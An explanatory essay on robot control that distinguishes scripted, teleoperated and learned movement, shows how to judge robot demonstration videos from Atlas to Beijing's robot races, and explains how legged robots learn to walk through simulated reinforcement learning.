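# Robots and physical work: scripted demonstrations, learned skills, and whether factory automation is outpacing AI-led scenarios

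## What is the difference between a scripted, a remote-controlled and a learned robot movement?

A robot is a machine that measures itself or its surroundings and moves in response. Stanford University's *The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2026* (2026) uses a similarly broad definition that includes vacuum cleaners, self-driving cars, drones, factory arms and remote-controlled surgical instruments. The International Organization for Standardization's robotics vocabulary (ISO, 2021) is narrower. It requires a robot to have "a degree of autonomy", meaning some ability to do its task from its own sensor readings without a person stepping in. Under that definition, a purely remote-controlled arm is only a "robotic device".

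Robot movements differ in where they come from, though everyday speech ignores that distinction. People may have fixed the movement beforehand, or software may have calculated it a moment ago from geometry and physics. Somebody may be steering the robot with a joystick, or a trained neural network may be choosing each movement. The four can look identical on film, but they respond differently when something is out of place.

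### Parts, and the loop that drives them

A robot's body is a chain of rigid pieces, called links, connected by joints. Some joints rotate like an elbow and others slide like a drawer. Actuators, usually electric motors, drive the joints. An arm ends in a tool such as a gripper, a welding gun or a spray gun. Some sensors measure the robot itself. Encoders measure the angle of each joint, and accelerometers and gyroscopes track the body's tilt and acceleration. Cameras, distance sensors and touch sensors measure the robot's surroundings. The controller, which is a computer and its software, sits between the sensors and the motors.

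The controller repeatedly reads the sensors, works out what the joints should do next and sends commands to the motors, in some tasks hundreds of times a second. If an elbow should be at 90 degrees and its encoder reads 88, the controller drives the motor harder, then eases off an instant later when the encoder reads 89.5.

Even a rigidly preprogrammed arm on a car line has this inner loop, so sensors are weak evidence that a robot is flexible. Robots differ in the layer above, which supplies the figure of 90 degrees. *Towards a Unified Understanding of Robot Manipulation* (2025), a survey, makes the same distinction. In the upper layer, engineers construct movements analytically, search for them by sampling or optimisation, or have a system learn them from data. Lower-level controllers then turn the result into positions, speeds or forces for each joint.

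### Arms, wheels and legs

An industrial robot is a reprogrammable, multi-jointed machine used in production, usually an arm fixed in place. The first, Unimate, started work at a General Motors plant in 1961, lifting hot metal out of a die-casting machine and stacking it. A fixed arm never has to balance, and its controller can always calculate where the gripper is relative to the floor.

Wheeled mobile robots carry goods around factories and warehouses. The simplest follow markers along a set route, while others build a map and locate themselves on it. A wheeled base with an arm is called a mobile manipulator.

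Legged robots can handle stairs and rough ground, but they are more complex and use more power. A four-legged robot walking slowly can lift one foot at a time and stand on the other three, while a two-legged robot has to manage its balance even when standing still. Humanoid robots have a roughly human body plan, though some ride on a wheeled base to avoid falling over. The argument for the human shape is that people built the physical world to fit people. But according to Stanford University's review, other kinds of robot do many of the jobs proposed for humanoids more effectively, including material handling and repetitive assembly.

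Engineers also distinguish locomotion, which is moving the robot's body from place to place, from manipulation, which is grasping, moving and changing objects. A robot can be excellent at locomotion and poor at manipulation.

### A path taught point by point

Suppose a robot has to put each box that comes down a conveyor belt on a shelf. One day, a box arrives 10 cm to the side of its usual place.

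The oldest way to program the job is to lead the arm through it. A worker moves the arm to a point above the belt and presses a button, and the controller stores the angle of every joint. The worker then lowers the arm to the box, closes the gripper, lifts the box, moves it across to the shelf and opens the gripper, recording each step. Lozano-Perez (1983), in *Robot Programming*, called this "guiding". The resulting program is a list of joint positions and signals to switch equipment on and off, which the robot replays. For spray painting, where the arm's whole path matters, the controller records closely spaced positions along it. Both are scripted motion, because people fixed the path in advance.

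A basic scripted program contains no conditions or calculations. It doesn't need them if a box always stops in the same spot, so factories make sure that it does. Lozano-Perez wrote that the vast majority of industrial applications at the time ran without significant external sensing. Engineers instead removed uncertainty from the surroundings by using feeders that delivered every part to a known position. Each new application required a large investment in design time and special equipment.

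If the box is 10 cm out of place, a scripted gripper still goes to the old spot and closes. It grips air, or catches a corner and tips the box over, and the arm then moves to the shelf without the box. Small additions to the program help. A common one compares the gap between the fingers after a grasp with the expected width, and signals an error if the box is missing. Another lowers the arm until it touches something and measures later movements from that point. Lozano-Perez gives such a program for an ASEA robot picking parts of unknown height off a pallet. It handles errors in height, but it would still miss a box that had slid sideways unless somebody had also programmed a sideways search.

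### A path computed from a physical model

A programmer can also store the rules for calculating the joint angles instead of the angles themselves. A camera above the belt locates the box, and the software chains together the positions it has. Write *Z* for the position and orientation of the robot's base in the room, *C* for those of the camera in the room, *B* for those of the box relative to the camera, and *G* for those of the gripper relative to the box when it has a proper hold. Each is a 4 × 4 matrix that combines a rotation and a shift. The target for the gripper, relative to the robot's base, is then

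*E* = *Z*⁻¹ *C* *B* *G*

A further calculation, called inverse kinematics, converts *E* into joint angles. There is rarely only one solution. Lozano-Perez puts the usual number at about eight for an arm with six independent joints. Some of these may drive the arm's elbow into the shelf, so the software needs a rule for choosing among them. It also needs a safe route, such as one that comes down on the box from above.

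When the box arrives 10 cm out of place, only *B* changes, and the arm goes to where the box is. If the belt keeps moving, the software updates the target from measurements of the belt. The computer calculates the path from geometry that people wrote down, so the path is neither fixed in advance nor learned.

This approach works as long as the model fits. The box must be in view, within reach and of a shape the software can recognise. In 1983, commercial vision systems required that parts not touch each other. *LeRobot* (Cadene, Aliberts and colleagues, 2026), which describes an open-source software library for robot learning, lists the general weaknesses. Errors compound as they pass from the vision module to the planner to the controller, and simplified equations miss much of what happens when real objects touch. A sagging carton with one flap open could make the grasp fail.

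### Teleoperation

ISO (2025), a draft revision of the same vocabulary, defines teleoperation as real-time control of a robot's motion by a human at a remote site. Its examples include bomb disposal and surgery. The operator may use a joystick or a virtual-reality headset. In another common arrangement, the operator moves a "leader" arm by hand, and a "follower" arm copies its joint positions. The equipment can be cheap, and Cadene and colleagues put the cost of one simple open-source arm at about €225.

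A remote-controlled robot can cope with a box 10 cm out of place because the operator notices it and reaches a little further, with no new software. The operator can also deal with the sagging carton and many mishaps that no engineer thought of. But because the operator supplies the judgement, remote control saves little labour unless one person can look after several machines. It also depends on the communication link. Stanford University's review describes how electronic jamming on the battlefield cuts operators off from their machines, which is one reason armies want robots that can carry on alone.

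### A learned policy

A policy is the rule that turns what a robot senses into its next movement. In a learned policy, that rule is usually a neural network, trained either by copying recorded human-controlled examples or by trial and error against a numerical reward. No one writes down where the box is or how to grasp it. The network takes in camera images and joint readings, produces a short run of movements, then takes fresh readings to produce the next run.

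Whether the learned arm follows the misplaced box depends on its training data. If boxes turned up all over the belt during training, it probably will. If they always sat in one spot, the network may have learned little more than the path to that spot. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports this second problem in vision-language-action models (VLAs), which take camera images and a written instruction and output robot movements. The models scored above 90% on LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tasks. But when the researchers moved an object, the gripper went to the object's old position. When they removed the object, the gripper still went there and closed on air, much as the taught arm does.

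In *RageVLA*, Singh and Kanjilal (2026) measured the effect of moving the object, with 200 simulated attempts at each distance. They tested π0.5, a VLA from Physical Intelligence, tuned on LIBERO's demonstrations, which show each task 50 times in almost the same layout. It succeeded every time with the object in its usual place, in 91–92% of attempts with the object 7 cm away, in about 60% at 14 cm and never at 35 cm. At 10 cm, it would probably fail 10–40% of the time. Their own policy, trained on about 130,000 generated examples with the objects in varied positions and orientations, succeeded in 98–99.5% of attempts at 7 cm and 88–94% at 14 cm.

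Varied data may not explain all of the difference, because the second policy also receives an explicit list of object positions and the researchers did not test the two changes separately. They did show that the policy uses the list, since its success rate fell from 96.5% to 21.5% when they shuffled the listed positions and left the camera images unchanged. None of these experiments used a physical robot.

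A learned policy fails less predictably than a taught path. When a box is out of place, an arm following a taught path misses it every time, as anyone who reads the program can predict. A learned policy misses it some of the time, and only trials can show how often.

### Why the categories mix

Many robots combine these sources. In the computed path above, the correct hold on the box, *G*, may come from a worker who guided the gripper into position. With the leader-and-follower arms that Cadene and colleagues describe, a person records examples by teleoperation, and a policy trained on those examples can then drive the same follower arm. The ISO draft uses the term "semi-autonomous mode" for control that a person and a program share at the same moment. The person may override the program to steer, or the program may override the person to avoid a collision.

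Legged robots best show how scripted, remote-controlled and learned movement can be mixed. Replaying stored joint angles works for an arm bolted to the floor, but a two-legged robot that did only that would soon fall, because when a foot slips or the floor gives slightly, the stored angles no longer suit the body's position. *Design and Control of a Bipedal Robotic Character* (2025) describes a solution. Artists animated the robot's walking, standing and short performances. Engineers then trained separate policies to imitate those animations, and an operator puppeteers the result with a two-joystick remote control. *Olaf* (2025) describes a similar approach for a robot version of the animated snowman. The operator's commands switch between a walking policy and a standing policy and trigger stored animations and sounds.

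Such a performance is both scripted and learned, and partly remote-controlled too. "Scripted" describes where the choreography came from, and "learned" describes how the controller carries it out without toppling. The box test still applies. If someone shoves a robot of this kind, the learned controller may well recover its footing, but if someone moves a prop 10 cm, the routine will go on as if it hadn't moved, unless somebody has added a camera and a way of using it.

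### Two claims about industry

How far robots have progressed beyond repeating a taught path matters for two claims about the economy. The first is that factory automation is itself driving a manufacturing revolution, with or without general AI (AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do). Stanford University's review comes close to this claim. It says that "a race in robotic automation is already underway" and presents robots as a remedy for the shortage of skilled labour in American manufacturing, which employs thirteen million people. But it attributes the race mainly to growing computing power for handling complex data, so it only weakly supports the idea that the revolution could happen without general AI. The second claim is that general AI will come first, automate mental work, and only afterwards transform industry. Taught arms can transform a factory that brings every box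 to the same spot, but the second claim depends on robots that can handle a box wherever it lands, or on AI that can redesign factories quickly enough to keep the box landing in the right place.

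## What does a video of a robot prove?

A genuine film of a robot proves that the machine made those movements at least once. Whether it proves more depends on what people set up in advance, what the robot sensed, whether anyone was steering it, and how many other attempts failed. Viewers can rarely see any of this, but the makers or reporters have since revealed much of it for a few famous demonstrations.

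### Atlas on the obstacle course

The American company Boston Dynamics built the humanoid robot Atlas for research. A 2017 film showed it jumping between boxes and doing a backflip, and an IEEE Spectrum writer at first took it for computer animation (*Boston Dynamics' Atlas Robot Shows Off Parkour Skills*). In 2021, the company filmed two Atlas robots crossing a course of plywood ramps, gaps, stairs and a balance beam, and finishing with matching backflips.

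The two films differ in a way viewers could not have seen. Boston Dynamics explains in its behind-the-scenes account of the 2021 shoot that Atlas performed its earlier dance and gymnastics routines without sensing its surroundings, although its controller constantly made corrections to keep it upright. By 2021, it was using a camera to find obstacles.

A technical article by Boston Dynamics describes how this worked. Engineers gave the robot a rough map of the course, with the stunt to perform at each obstacle. They had also prepared a library of moves, using software to work out how the body should launch, tuck and land. During the run, a depth camera measured the distance to nearby surfaces 15 times a second. Software picked out the flat faces of the boxes and ramps, planned footsteps on them and chose the closest matching move from the library. The controller then adjusted forces, posture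 and timing by repeatedly predicting the next stretch of movement, so a jump designed for a 40 cm platform could also work for a 52 cm one.

If someone moved a box half a metre to the side, Atlas would find it and jump there, but it would stop if the box was too far away. That is much better than an arm replaying a taught path, although people still chose every stunt and its place in the sequence. Futurism reported that Benjamin Stephens, who led the controls work, called the performance "kind of a choreographed routine" in the company's video. Neither of the company's accounts mentions an operator steering the robots.

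Atlas's developers said that during filming the robot got the vault over the beam right about half the time, and on the other runs it cleared the beam but fell backwards. Stephens said that every move had a small chance of failing and that the routine combined almost 90 seconds of moves. These chances add up quickly. If a routine had 20 moves and each worked 98% of the time, the robot would complete all of them in 0.98^20, or about 67%, of attempts. Adding one vault that works half the time would lower the figure to about 33%.

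### The arithmetic of the clean take

A robot that fails most of the time can still star in a flawless film. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and one attempt doesn't affect the next, the chance of at least one clean take in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

For a robot that succeeds 30% of the time, ten attempts give 1 − 0.7^10, or about 97%.

| Success rate per attempt | Chance of a clean take in 1 attempt | In 10 attempts | In 50 attempts |
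|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 92% |
| 30% | 30% | 97% | over 99.9% |
| 95% | 95% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

If a robot's makers could try ten times and publish the best attempt, a video of a success barely helps distinguish a robot that succeeds 30% of the time from one that succeeds 95% of the time, because both would nearly always succeed at least once. A single attempt, announced beforehand, is better evidence, because the 95% robot is about three times as likely to succeed. Ten attempts shown in full, all successful, would be nearly conclusive. The better robot would manage that about 60% of the time, and the worse one about six times in a million.

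Real takes are not quite independent. The Atlas engineers studied the robot's logs after failures and looked for adjustments, which should make later takes better than earlier ones. Hot motors and worn parts tend to make later takes worse. Makers can also choose which tasks to film. If they try 20 and film only the three that work, even a full record of the takes would make the robot look more capable than it is.

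### "We, Robot": a live show with hidden operators

A live demonstration stops the maker from choosing the best take, but the audience can't necessarily tell who is controlling the robot. On 10 October 2024, Tesla's Optimus humanoids mingled with guests at "We, Robot", the company's robotaxi unveiling near Los Angeles. They poured drinks, gave high fives and played rock, paper, scissors.

*Tesla Optimus Bots were remotely operated at Cybercab event* (2024), a Bloomberg report published by The Star, gives the fullest account of how the robots operated at the event. Citing unnamed people familiar with the event, it reports that the prototypes used AI to walk without outside control, but that employees elsewhere oversaw many of their interactions with guests. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, had asked for the robots only about three weeks earlier, which left too little time to prepare the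 software. One guest's video appears to show a robot bartender saying it was being "assisted by a human". Musk did not mention the human assistance in his webcast remarks. Gene Munster, an investor who attended, said he had been "fooled".

Musk told the crowd that Optimus was "not a canned video", according to Understanding AI (2026). That was accurate, but a person wearing a headset can still be controlling the robot in a live, unscripted demonstration.

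The evening was still informative about the robot's body. If a person can pour a drink by controlling a robot's arms and hands, then they are good enough for pouring drinks, and the robot still needs software to replace the person. *Understanding AI* draws the same conclusion about Optimus as a bartender.

A year later, Musk wrote that the movements in a clip of Optimus practising martial arts were "AI, not tele-operated" (Fortune, 2025). Even if nobody was steering the robot, it could have been performing a fixed routine.

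### Kung fu at the Spring Festival Gala

On 16 February 2026, humanoid robots from the Chinese company Unitree performed martial arts beside human experts at the Spring Festival Gala, China's televised new-year show. They wielded swords and nunchucks and did backflips in a live broadcast, according to the Shanghai government's *Spring festival gala highlights China's tech ambitions via robotics showcase* (2026). At the previous year's gala, Unitree's robots walked stiffly across the stage waving handkerchiefs.

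In the press release *Kung Fu Meets Spring* (2026), Unitree Robotics calls its robots' routine the first "fully autonomous" martial arts performance by a group of humanoids. Each robot worked out its position hundreds of times a second by combining readings from its own body with those from a lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. Small position errors build up over a long routine, and a flip can make ordinary positioning software lose track of the robot, so Unitree tuned its control models to let the robots correct their positions while they performed. A central system kept dozens of robots in time with one another.

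*Understanding AI* agrees that nobody controlled the dance moves remotely, so "autonomous" here means that the robots balanced themselves and found their own places on the stage. The release does not describe a robot choosing its next move or responding to a human partner. If one of the martial artists had missed a cue, the robots would probably have continued the routine.

The show is better evidence of reliability than an edited film would be, because dozens of machines had to complete it live. But they had rehearsed, and they used known props on a prepared stage.

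### A race that scored autonomy

The organisers of Beijing's humanoid half-marathon on 19 April 2026 ranked autonomous and remote-controlled robots together but multiplied the remote-controlled robots' times by 1.2, according to the Beijing government's *Who is Winner?* (2026). A judge in a golf cart accompanied each robot and recorded rule violations, battery swaps and penalties.

The time penalty for remote control decided the race. A remote-controlled robot from Honor, a Chinese phone maker, crossed the line first in 48 minutes 19 seconds, CGTN (2026) reported, but multiplying its time by 1.2 raised it to about 57:59. The title went to another Honor robot, which navigated for itself and finished in 50:26. The remote-controlled robot would have needed to run the course in about 42 minutes to beat it. According to ANTARA (2026), close to 40% of the robots attempted the course on their own.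 They faced 22 turns, slopes of up to 8%, narrowed paths and a traffic island.

Both Honor times beat the human record of 57:20, but the human runner had no battery changes or repair crew. Yang (2026), in *Honor robots claim top 3 spots at Beijing half marathon*, reports that an Honor robot called "Lightning" hit a barricade and fell in the final sprint, then finished after staff adjusted it. Yang identifies it as the winner, but CGTN uses the same name for the remote-controlled robot, so it isn't clear which of them needed help.

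In August, Beijing hosted the World Humanoid Robot Games. The Beijing government (2026) had announced beforehand that the 100 metres would be fully autonomous. The winner took 8.64 seconds, compared with Usain Bolt's 9.58. Several runners, including the champion, then crashed into a padded barrier. Staff sprayed some of them with fire extinguishers and carried almost all of them off on stretchers, as the Associated Press reported in *A robot sprinter shatters a 100-meter record again as sparks fly* (2026). The race showed that a robot could sprint down a track without a driver, but not that it could stop on its own.

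### What the spectacles do establish

Some of these demonstrations are real evidence of progress. Races in particular allow a fair comparison from one year to the next, because officials time every entrant and nobody can discard a bad run. In the first half-marathon, in 2025, only six of 21 robots finished, according to Smithsonian Magazine, and the winner took two hours and 40 minutes. This year a robot of the same model as the 2025 winner finished in an hour and a quarter. In the 100 metres, the winning time fell from over 20 seconds to under nine.

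Some of the engineering should be useful elsewhere. Honor's engineer Du Xiaodi told reporters that the robot's liquid cooling and structural reliability could carry over to industry (PBS, 2026). Heat is a real obstacle to useful work. *Understanding AI* cites an industry analyst's estimate that Unitree's G1, one of the most common humanoids, can work for five to 15 minutes before it has to stop for ten. A robot that can run hard for 50 minutes, even with a battery change, has gone a long way towards solving that problem. Scott Kuindersma, who led the Atlas team, made a similar case for parkour, saying that pushing one difficult machine to its limits produced hardware and software for all of the company's robots.

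A robot that can do a backflip can't necessarily load a dishwasher. Jonathan Hurst, a co-founder of the humanoid maker Agility Robotics, argues in Ars Technica's *The skeptic's guide to humanoid robots going viral on the Internet* that viewers assume otherwise because the robot is shaped like a human. They know what else a person who dances can do and assume the robot can do the same, though few people would assume this about a dancing robot arm.

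A robot that can do acrobatics can't necessarily do housework, because the two make different demands. Deepak Pathak, who runs the robotics company Skild AI, showed an audience a film of his company's robot skipping along a pavement and pointed out that "apart from the ground, the robot is not interacting with anything" (Fortune, 2025). The ground stays still, but a bottle can slip or tip over, and a bag changes shape when a gripper closes on it. A film of a backflip is therefore strong evidence that a robot has good motors and balance, but very weak evidence that it can handle objects.

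### Six questions for any demonstration

1. Was the robot autonomous, or was someone operating it? Dipam Patel, a robotics researcher at Purdue University, advises in the Ars Technica guide that viewers should be very doubtful unless the maker explicitly says it was completely autonomous. Often the maker doesn't say. Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026), a small survey of ten makers' videos, found that three carried a clear statement of autonomy, all from the company Figure. One had partial labels, five had none, and the survey could not check the last. Even a clear label may mean only that nobody was steering, as at the gala.

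2. At what speed does the film play? Patel notes that robots are usually very slow and that companies may show them at two or four times normal speed. A job that takes one minute in a film at four times normal speed took the robot four minutes.

3. How many takes did the makers record, and how many failed? Without both numbers, a clean take says very little about the success rate.

4. Had the robot trained with these objects, in this room? *Understanding AI* describes a demonstration at a trade fair in March 2026 in which a robot from the company Generalist put a phone into its box and took it out again. What impressed roboticists was that, by the company's account, it had not trained the robot in the exhibition hall. Earlier demonstrations could fail because the lighting changed.

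5. What happens if someone pushes the robot or moves the object? A later film of Atlas, made with the Toyota Research Institute, includes this test. While the robot is packing and sorting, researchers close the lid of its box and slide the box across the floor, and Atlas has to adjust. It is hard to fake with a fixed path, though an operator could still pass it.

6. How often did a person step in? This includes picking the robot up, restarting it, or taking over by remote control for a few seconds. The rule that Figure uses in its own tests, as Token Runner quotes it, is a sensible one: if a person has to intervene for safety, the attempt counts as a failure.

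A viewer can answer the second question from the video alone if it shows a clock or a person moving at normal speed, and can sometimes answer the fifth from the video too. The other questions require a record from the maker or, better, from someone independent.

### Twenty-four hours in a convenience store

On 2 and 3 November 2026, the Chinese company AgiBot livestreamed six of its G2 humanoids working a 24-hour shift at an operating convenience store in Shanghai. TechSpot's *Six humanoid robots worked a 24-hour shift at a convenience store* (2026) reports that they completed 1,730 tasks, including 683 greetings, 369 item retrievals and deliveries, and 147 coffees.

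AgiBot ran the stream live as one long attempt, so it could not speed up the footage or show only its best take, and the public could watch the robots fail. Only four of the six robots passed the assessment at the end. The robot that patrolled the shelves could not keep up with the pace of sales. The cleaning robot came across a full rubbish bin during the night, left its route and ran out of the store.

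AgiBot also let participants make the tasks harder. They put obstacles in the robots' way, asked them to tell ordinary Coke from sugar-free, and shook a container while a robot tried to pick food out of it. These are the right sort of tests, but TechSpot does not report how often the robots passed them.

The setting also counts in AgiBot's favour, because it was a working shop. Figure streamed its humanoids sorting parcels for more than 24 hours at its own headquarters in San Jose, according to Humanoid Guide's *Figure AI humanoids demonstrate 24-hour sorting in livestream*. There, the company could arrange everything to suit the robots. But AgiBot may have trained its robots on the shop's shelves and coffee machine for weeks, and readers couldn't tell from the published tally.

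Greetings make up 39% of the 1,730 tasks. The remaining 1,047, shared among six robots over 24 hours, come to about seven per robot per hour, or one every eight minutes. This low rate may partly reflect a lack of customers overnight, so it is a poor measure of the robots' top speed, but it also doesn't show that they could match a busy shop assistant.

The biggest gap in the evidence is how much human help the robots needed, if any. TechSpot notes that the report of the event omits whether they required assistance, maintenance or charging breaks. Someone presumably had to retrieve the cleaning robot from the street. The number of completed tasks could be the same with or without a technician standing by all night.

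## How do legged robots learn to walk, run and dance?

Engineers usually train a legged robot to walk in a computer simulation, where falls do no damage, and then copy the finished control policy onto the physical machine, a step called sim-to-real transfer. The training method is reinforcement learning, which improves the policy through trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. Until a few years ago, most legged robots instead used software that planned every step from a model of the robot's physics.

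### Planning each step from a model

*Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots* (Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues, 2019) explains how a typical planning controller divides walking into stages. One module treats the robot as a single heavy point on a weightless leg and calculates where the foot should land next. Another plots the foot's path through the air, and a third drives the motors to follow it. Many two-legged robots also track the zero-moment point, where the ground's combined force on the feet effectively acts. If this point reaches the edge of the supporting foot, the robot starts to tip.

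An engineer can read such a controller and check each stage. But modelling the robot as a heavy point on a stick leaves out most of its body, so the calculation holds only for fairly gentle movements. Hwangbo and colleagues write that skilled engineers spent months tuning these controllers by hand for every new robot, and sometimes for every new manoeuvre. Software can instead search for a whole movement using a fuller model of the body, much as Boston Dynamics did to design Atlas's parkour moves. This takes far more computing, and engineers usually have to specify in advance where or when the feet will touch the ground.

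### Twenty minutes of training

Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a walking policy for ANYmal, a four-legged robot the size of a medium dog that researchers at ETH Zurich have used for years. Recent humanoid projects use variations on the same procedure:

1. The simulator places 4,096 copies of the robot on artificial ground and gives each one a command, such as a forward speed.
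2. Fifty times per simulated second, the policy takes in the robot's speed, tilt and joint angles, its own previous output, and 108 measurements of the height of the surrounding ground. It outputs a target angle for every joint. At first the outputs are more or less random and the robots fall over.
3. The software scores each moment with the reward.
4. After 24 of these moments, about half a second, the learning algorithm adjusts the network so that movements that turned out better than expected become more likely. It limits the size of each adjustment, so that one lucky batch doesn't upset everything learned so far.
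5. Fallen robots start again, and the cycle repeats 1,500 times.

This adds up to about 147 million moments, or 34 days of walking for a single robot. It took less than 20 minutes on one graphics processor.

The terrain gets more difficult as the robots improve. Stairs start with steps 5 cm high and go up to 20 cm. A robot that walks off the edge of its patch starts on a harder one next time, and a robot that covers less than half the expected distance goes back to an easier one.

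### What the reward contains

Lyu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *STEP*, list 23 reward terms for a humanoid. Four of them deal with speed, upright posture, energy and falls:

*r* = 1.2 exp(−|*u* − *v*|² / 0.25) + 0.5 exp(−|*g*| / 0.25) − 0.0001 *P* − 10 *N* + …

Here *u* is the commanded velocity and *v* is the actual velocity, both in metres per second. *g* measures how far the body leans (zero when upright), *P* measures the power going through the joints, and *N* is the number of body parts other than feet that are touching something.

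A robot that walks exactly as commanded earns 1.2 from the speed term. If the command is 1 m/s and it reaches only 0.5 m/s, it earns 0.44. Leaning by 15 degrees cuts the posture term from 0.5 to about 0.18. Putting a knee on the ground subtracts 10, several times the most the robot can earn at that moment from everything else.

None of these four terms describes how to swing a leg. Rudin and colleagues didn't prescribe a gait either, and their policies always ended up trotting. But a policy will exploit any loophole in the reward. Some of theirs dragged a leg or carried the body oddly low until the researchers adjusted the reward weights. To get Cassie, a two-legged robot, to walk with the same method, they had to add a reward for standing on one foot. Many of the other terms in *STEP* close such loopholes by penalizing the robot for sliding its feet, placing them too close together or moving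 jerkily.

### Crossing from simulation to a real robot

A real robot's motors don't respond exactly as a simulator's equations predict. ANYmal's motors turn its joints through springs, with delays in both the electronics and the mechanics. Hwangbo and colleagues spent more than a week tuning a conventional model of the motors without much success. They then recorded less than four minutes of real joint movement and trained a small neural network to predict the force each joint would produce. When they trained walking policies with the conventional model instead, the real robot could not take a step without falling.

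Engineers vary what they can't measure precisely during training. Hwangbo and colleagues trained on 30 versions of the robot, with the masses of its parts off by up to 15%. Rudin and colleagues varied the friction of the ground by a factor of 2.5, added errors to the sensor readings and pushed every robot every ten seconds. Zhang, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *RPL*, also randomised the delay of a humanoid's cameras. A policy that works across all these versions can't depend on any one of them being exact, so it has a better chance of working on the real robot.

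Small errors in a simulator can still make a policy perform badly on a real robot. In *Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild*, Miki, Lee and colleagues (2022) found that their policy had learned to exploit the slightly sloping fronts of the simulated stairs. It transferred badly to real stairs, so they rebuilt the simulated ones out of boxes.

Hwangbo and colleagues trained the 2019 policies in at most 11 hours on an ordinary computer. One made ANYmal run at 1.5 m/s, 25% faster than its previous record. Another got the robot back on its feet from all nine fallen positions they tried, including one almost upside down. In a test with changing speed commands, the best planning controller's speed error was nearly twice that of the learned policy. All of these tests were on flat ground.

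### Teacher and student policies

Outdoors, a robot can't directly measure how slippery or soft the ground is. In *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain*, Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues (2020) tried to train a policy using only ANYmal's joint and body-motion sensors. The policy failed to learn in a reasonable time, so they split the training into two stages.

A teacher policy learns first, by reinforcement learning. It exists only in simulation, where it receives the exact shape of the ground, the friction and the forces on each foot. A student policy then learns to copy it, using only a recent history of readings that the real robot could supply. The student controls the simulated robot, and the software records what the teacher would have done in each situation the student gets into, including those that result from its own mistakes. Training reduces the sum

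(*a*ₜ − *a*ₛ)² + (*l*ₜ − *l*ₛ)²

where *a* is the movement chosen and *l* is an internal summary of the terrain, for the teacher (*t*) and the student (*s*). The student has to work out that summary from the motion of its legs. A foot that stops too early has probably hit a step, for instance, and ANYmal developed a reflex of lifting a trapped foot higher, which nobody had programmed. *Learning-based legged locomotion; state of the art and future perspectives* (2024), a review, credits this work with first showing that the method succeeds on four-legged robots and beats planning controllers on rough terrain.

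The student was blind, however, so it would have walked off a cliff if steered toward one. Miki and colleagues added a map of the ground ahead, built from laser or camera measurements. During training they corrupted the map, making it useless in a tenth of episodes, so the student had to learn when to rely on feedback from its legs instead. The blind controller began to fail at steps of 20 cm, while the new one managed 30.5 cm. The top speed on flat ground also doubled, from 0.6 to 1.2 m/s. When the researchers covered the sensors, the robot bumped into the first stair and then climbed it.

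ANYmal also completed a 2.2 km mountain hike in Switzerland without falling. It took 78 minutes, two minutes more than a hiking planner predicts for a person. People helped only to refit a detached shoe and change the batteries. This kind of policy controls only how the robot steps, so a person or separate navigation software still has to supply the direction.

### How well do humanoids walk now?

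The best recent humanoid results are close to perfect on single obstacles. Lyu and colleagues, several of whom work for the robot's maker, Noetix, ran the E1 humanoid 20 times on each of five indoor tests, and it succeeded in 98 of the 100 runs. It never failed on 20 cm stairs, a 40 cm platform, randomly placed stepping stones, or 15 cm stairs that it went up and down backwards, with its camera facing away from the direction of travel. Both failures were in its 20 attempts to cross a 70 cm gap.

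Robots succeed less often on longer courses. Zhang and colleagues tested a Unitree G1 on a course with a slope, two kinds of stairs and stepping stones 60 cm apart. The course was about 200 m long and took around two minutes, and any misstep counted as a failure. The robot completed six runs out of ten. In simulation, the same policy had completed a similar course 20 times out of 20, so a perfect score in simulation is weak evidence that a real robot will succeed.

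Finishing six runs out of ten is still more impressive than it sounds, because if a run takes about 400 steps, the robot fails on only about one step in 800. Ten runs are too few to estimate the success rate precisely, since a true rate anywhere between about 26% and 88% could plausibly produce the same result.

Other researchers have concentrated on speed or endurance. In *FastStair* (2026), a full-size humanoid called LimX Oli climbed 33 stairs at the Canton Tower in 12 seconds, reaching 1.65 m/s. The climb shows how fast the robot can go, but not how often it falls. The humanoid in *Hiking in the Wild* (2026) walked over several staircases and flat stretches for four minutes without falling or needing physical help. Its developers used separate policies for stairs, platforms and running, and the robot had to stop and stand before switching between them.

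A small change in step height can greatly affect how well a legged robot handles stairs. *Mind Your Steps* (2026) reports that a humanoid succeeded in 95% of tests on spiral stairs with 8 cm steps, but in only 12% with 13 cm steps. These tests were presumably simulated. Most of the falls on the 13 cm steps happened because a foot hit the front of a step.

How much a robot needs to see depends on the terrain. In *Explicit Stair Geometry Conditioning for Robust Humanoid Locomotion* (2026), a blind policy had a low success rate on stairs, yet the E1 managed stairs backward without seeing them. When Lyu and colleagues froze the camera picture in simulation, their policy still climbed stairs every time but never crossed a gap or stepping stones. A delay of only 20 milliseconds made a simpler version of the policy fail on the stones.

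### How a fixed dance runs on a learned controller

Rewarding a robot for speed and balance teaches it to walk, but not to perform a particular dance. For that, engineers use motion tracking. They record a person with cameras or a motion-capture suit, or have an artist animate the movement. Software then adapts the movement to the robot's different limb lengths and joint limits. The result, called a reference, lists the joint angles the robot should have at each instant.

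Reinforcement learning then works as before, except that the main reward is closeness to the reference. A simplified version is

*r* = exp(−|*q* − *q*\*|² / *σ*²)

where *q* holds the robot's joint angles, *q*\* holds the reference angles for that instant, and *σ* sets how much error the reward tolerates. The full reward usually also compares the positions and speeds of body parts.

Suppose a robot's right foot slips twelve seconds into a dance, when the reference motion has its left knee at 40 degrees. In training, the policy would have lost all the reward from the rest of the dance if the robot fell, so it has learned to bend the knee differently for a moment, recover and rejoin the routine instead of sticking to 40 degrees. A controller like this can run even a performance as fixed as the kung fu at the Spring Festival Gala.

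The reference motion can come from a live person as well as a file. *DemoHLM* (Fu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) describes one controller, GMT, that tracks many different motions, and another, TWIST, that lets a person control a humanoid's whole body in real time. A robot could therefore balance in much the same way whether it was performing a stored dance or copying somebody backstage.

*STEP* uses human-like motion more loosely. A second network scores how closely the robot's movements resemble a set of examples, and this score forms part of the reward. The robot learns a more natural gait without having to place each foot at a set time.

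### Why did walking come before handling objects?

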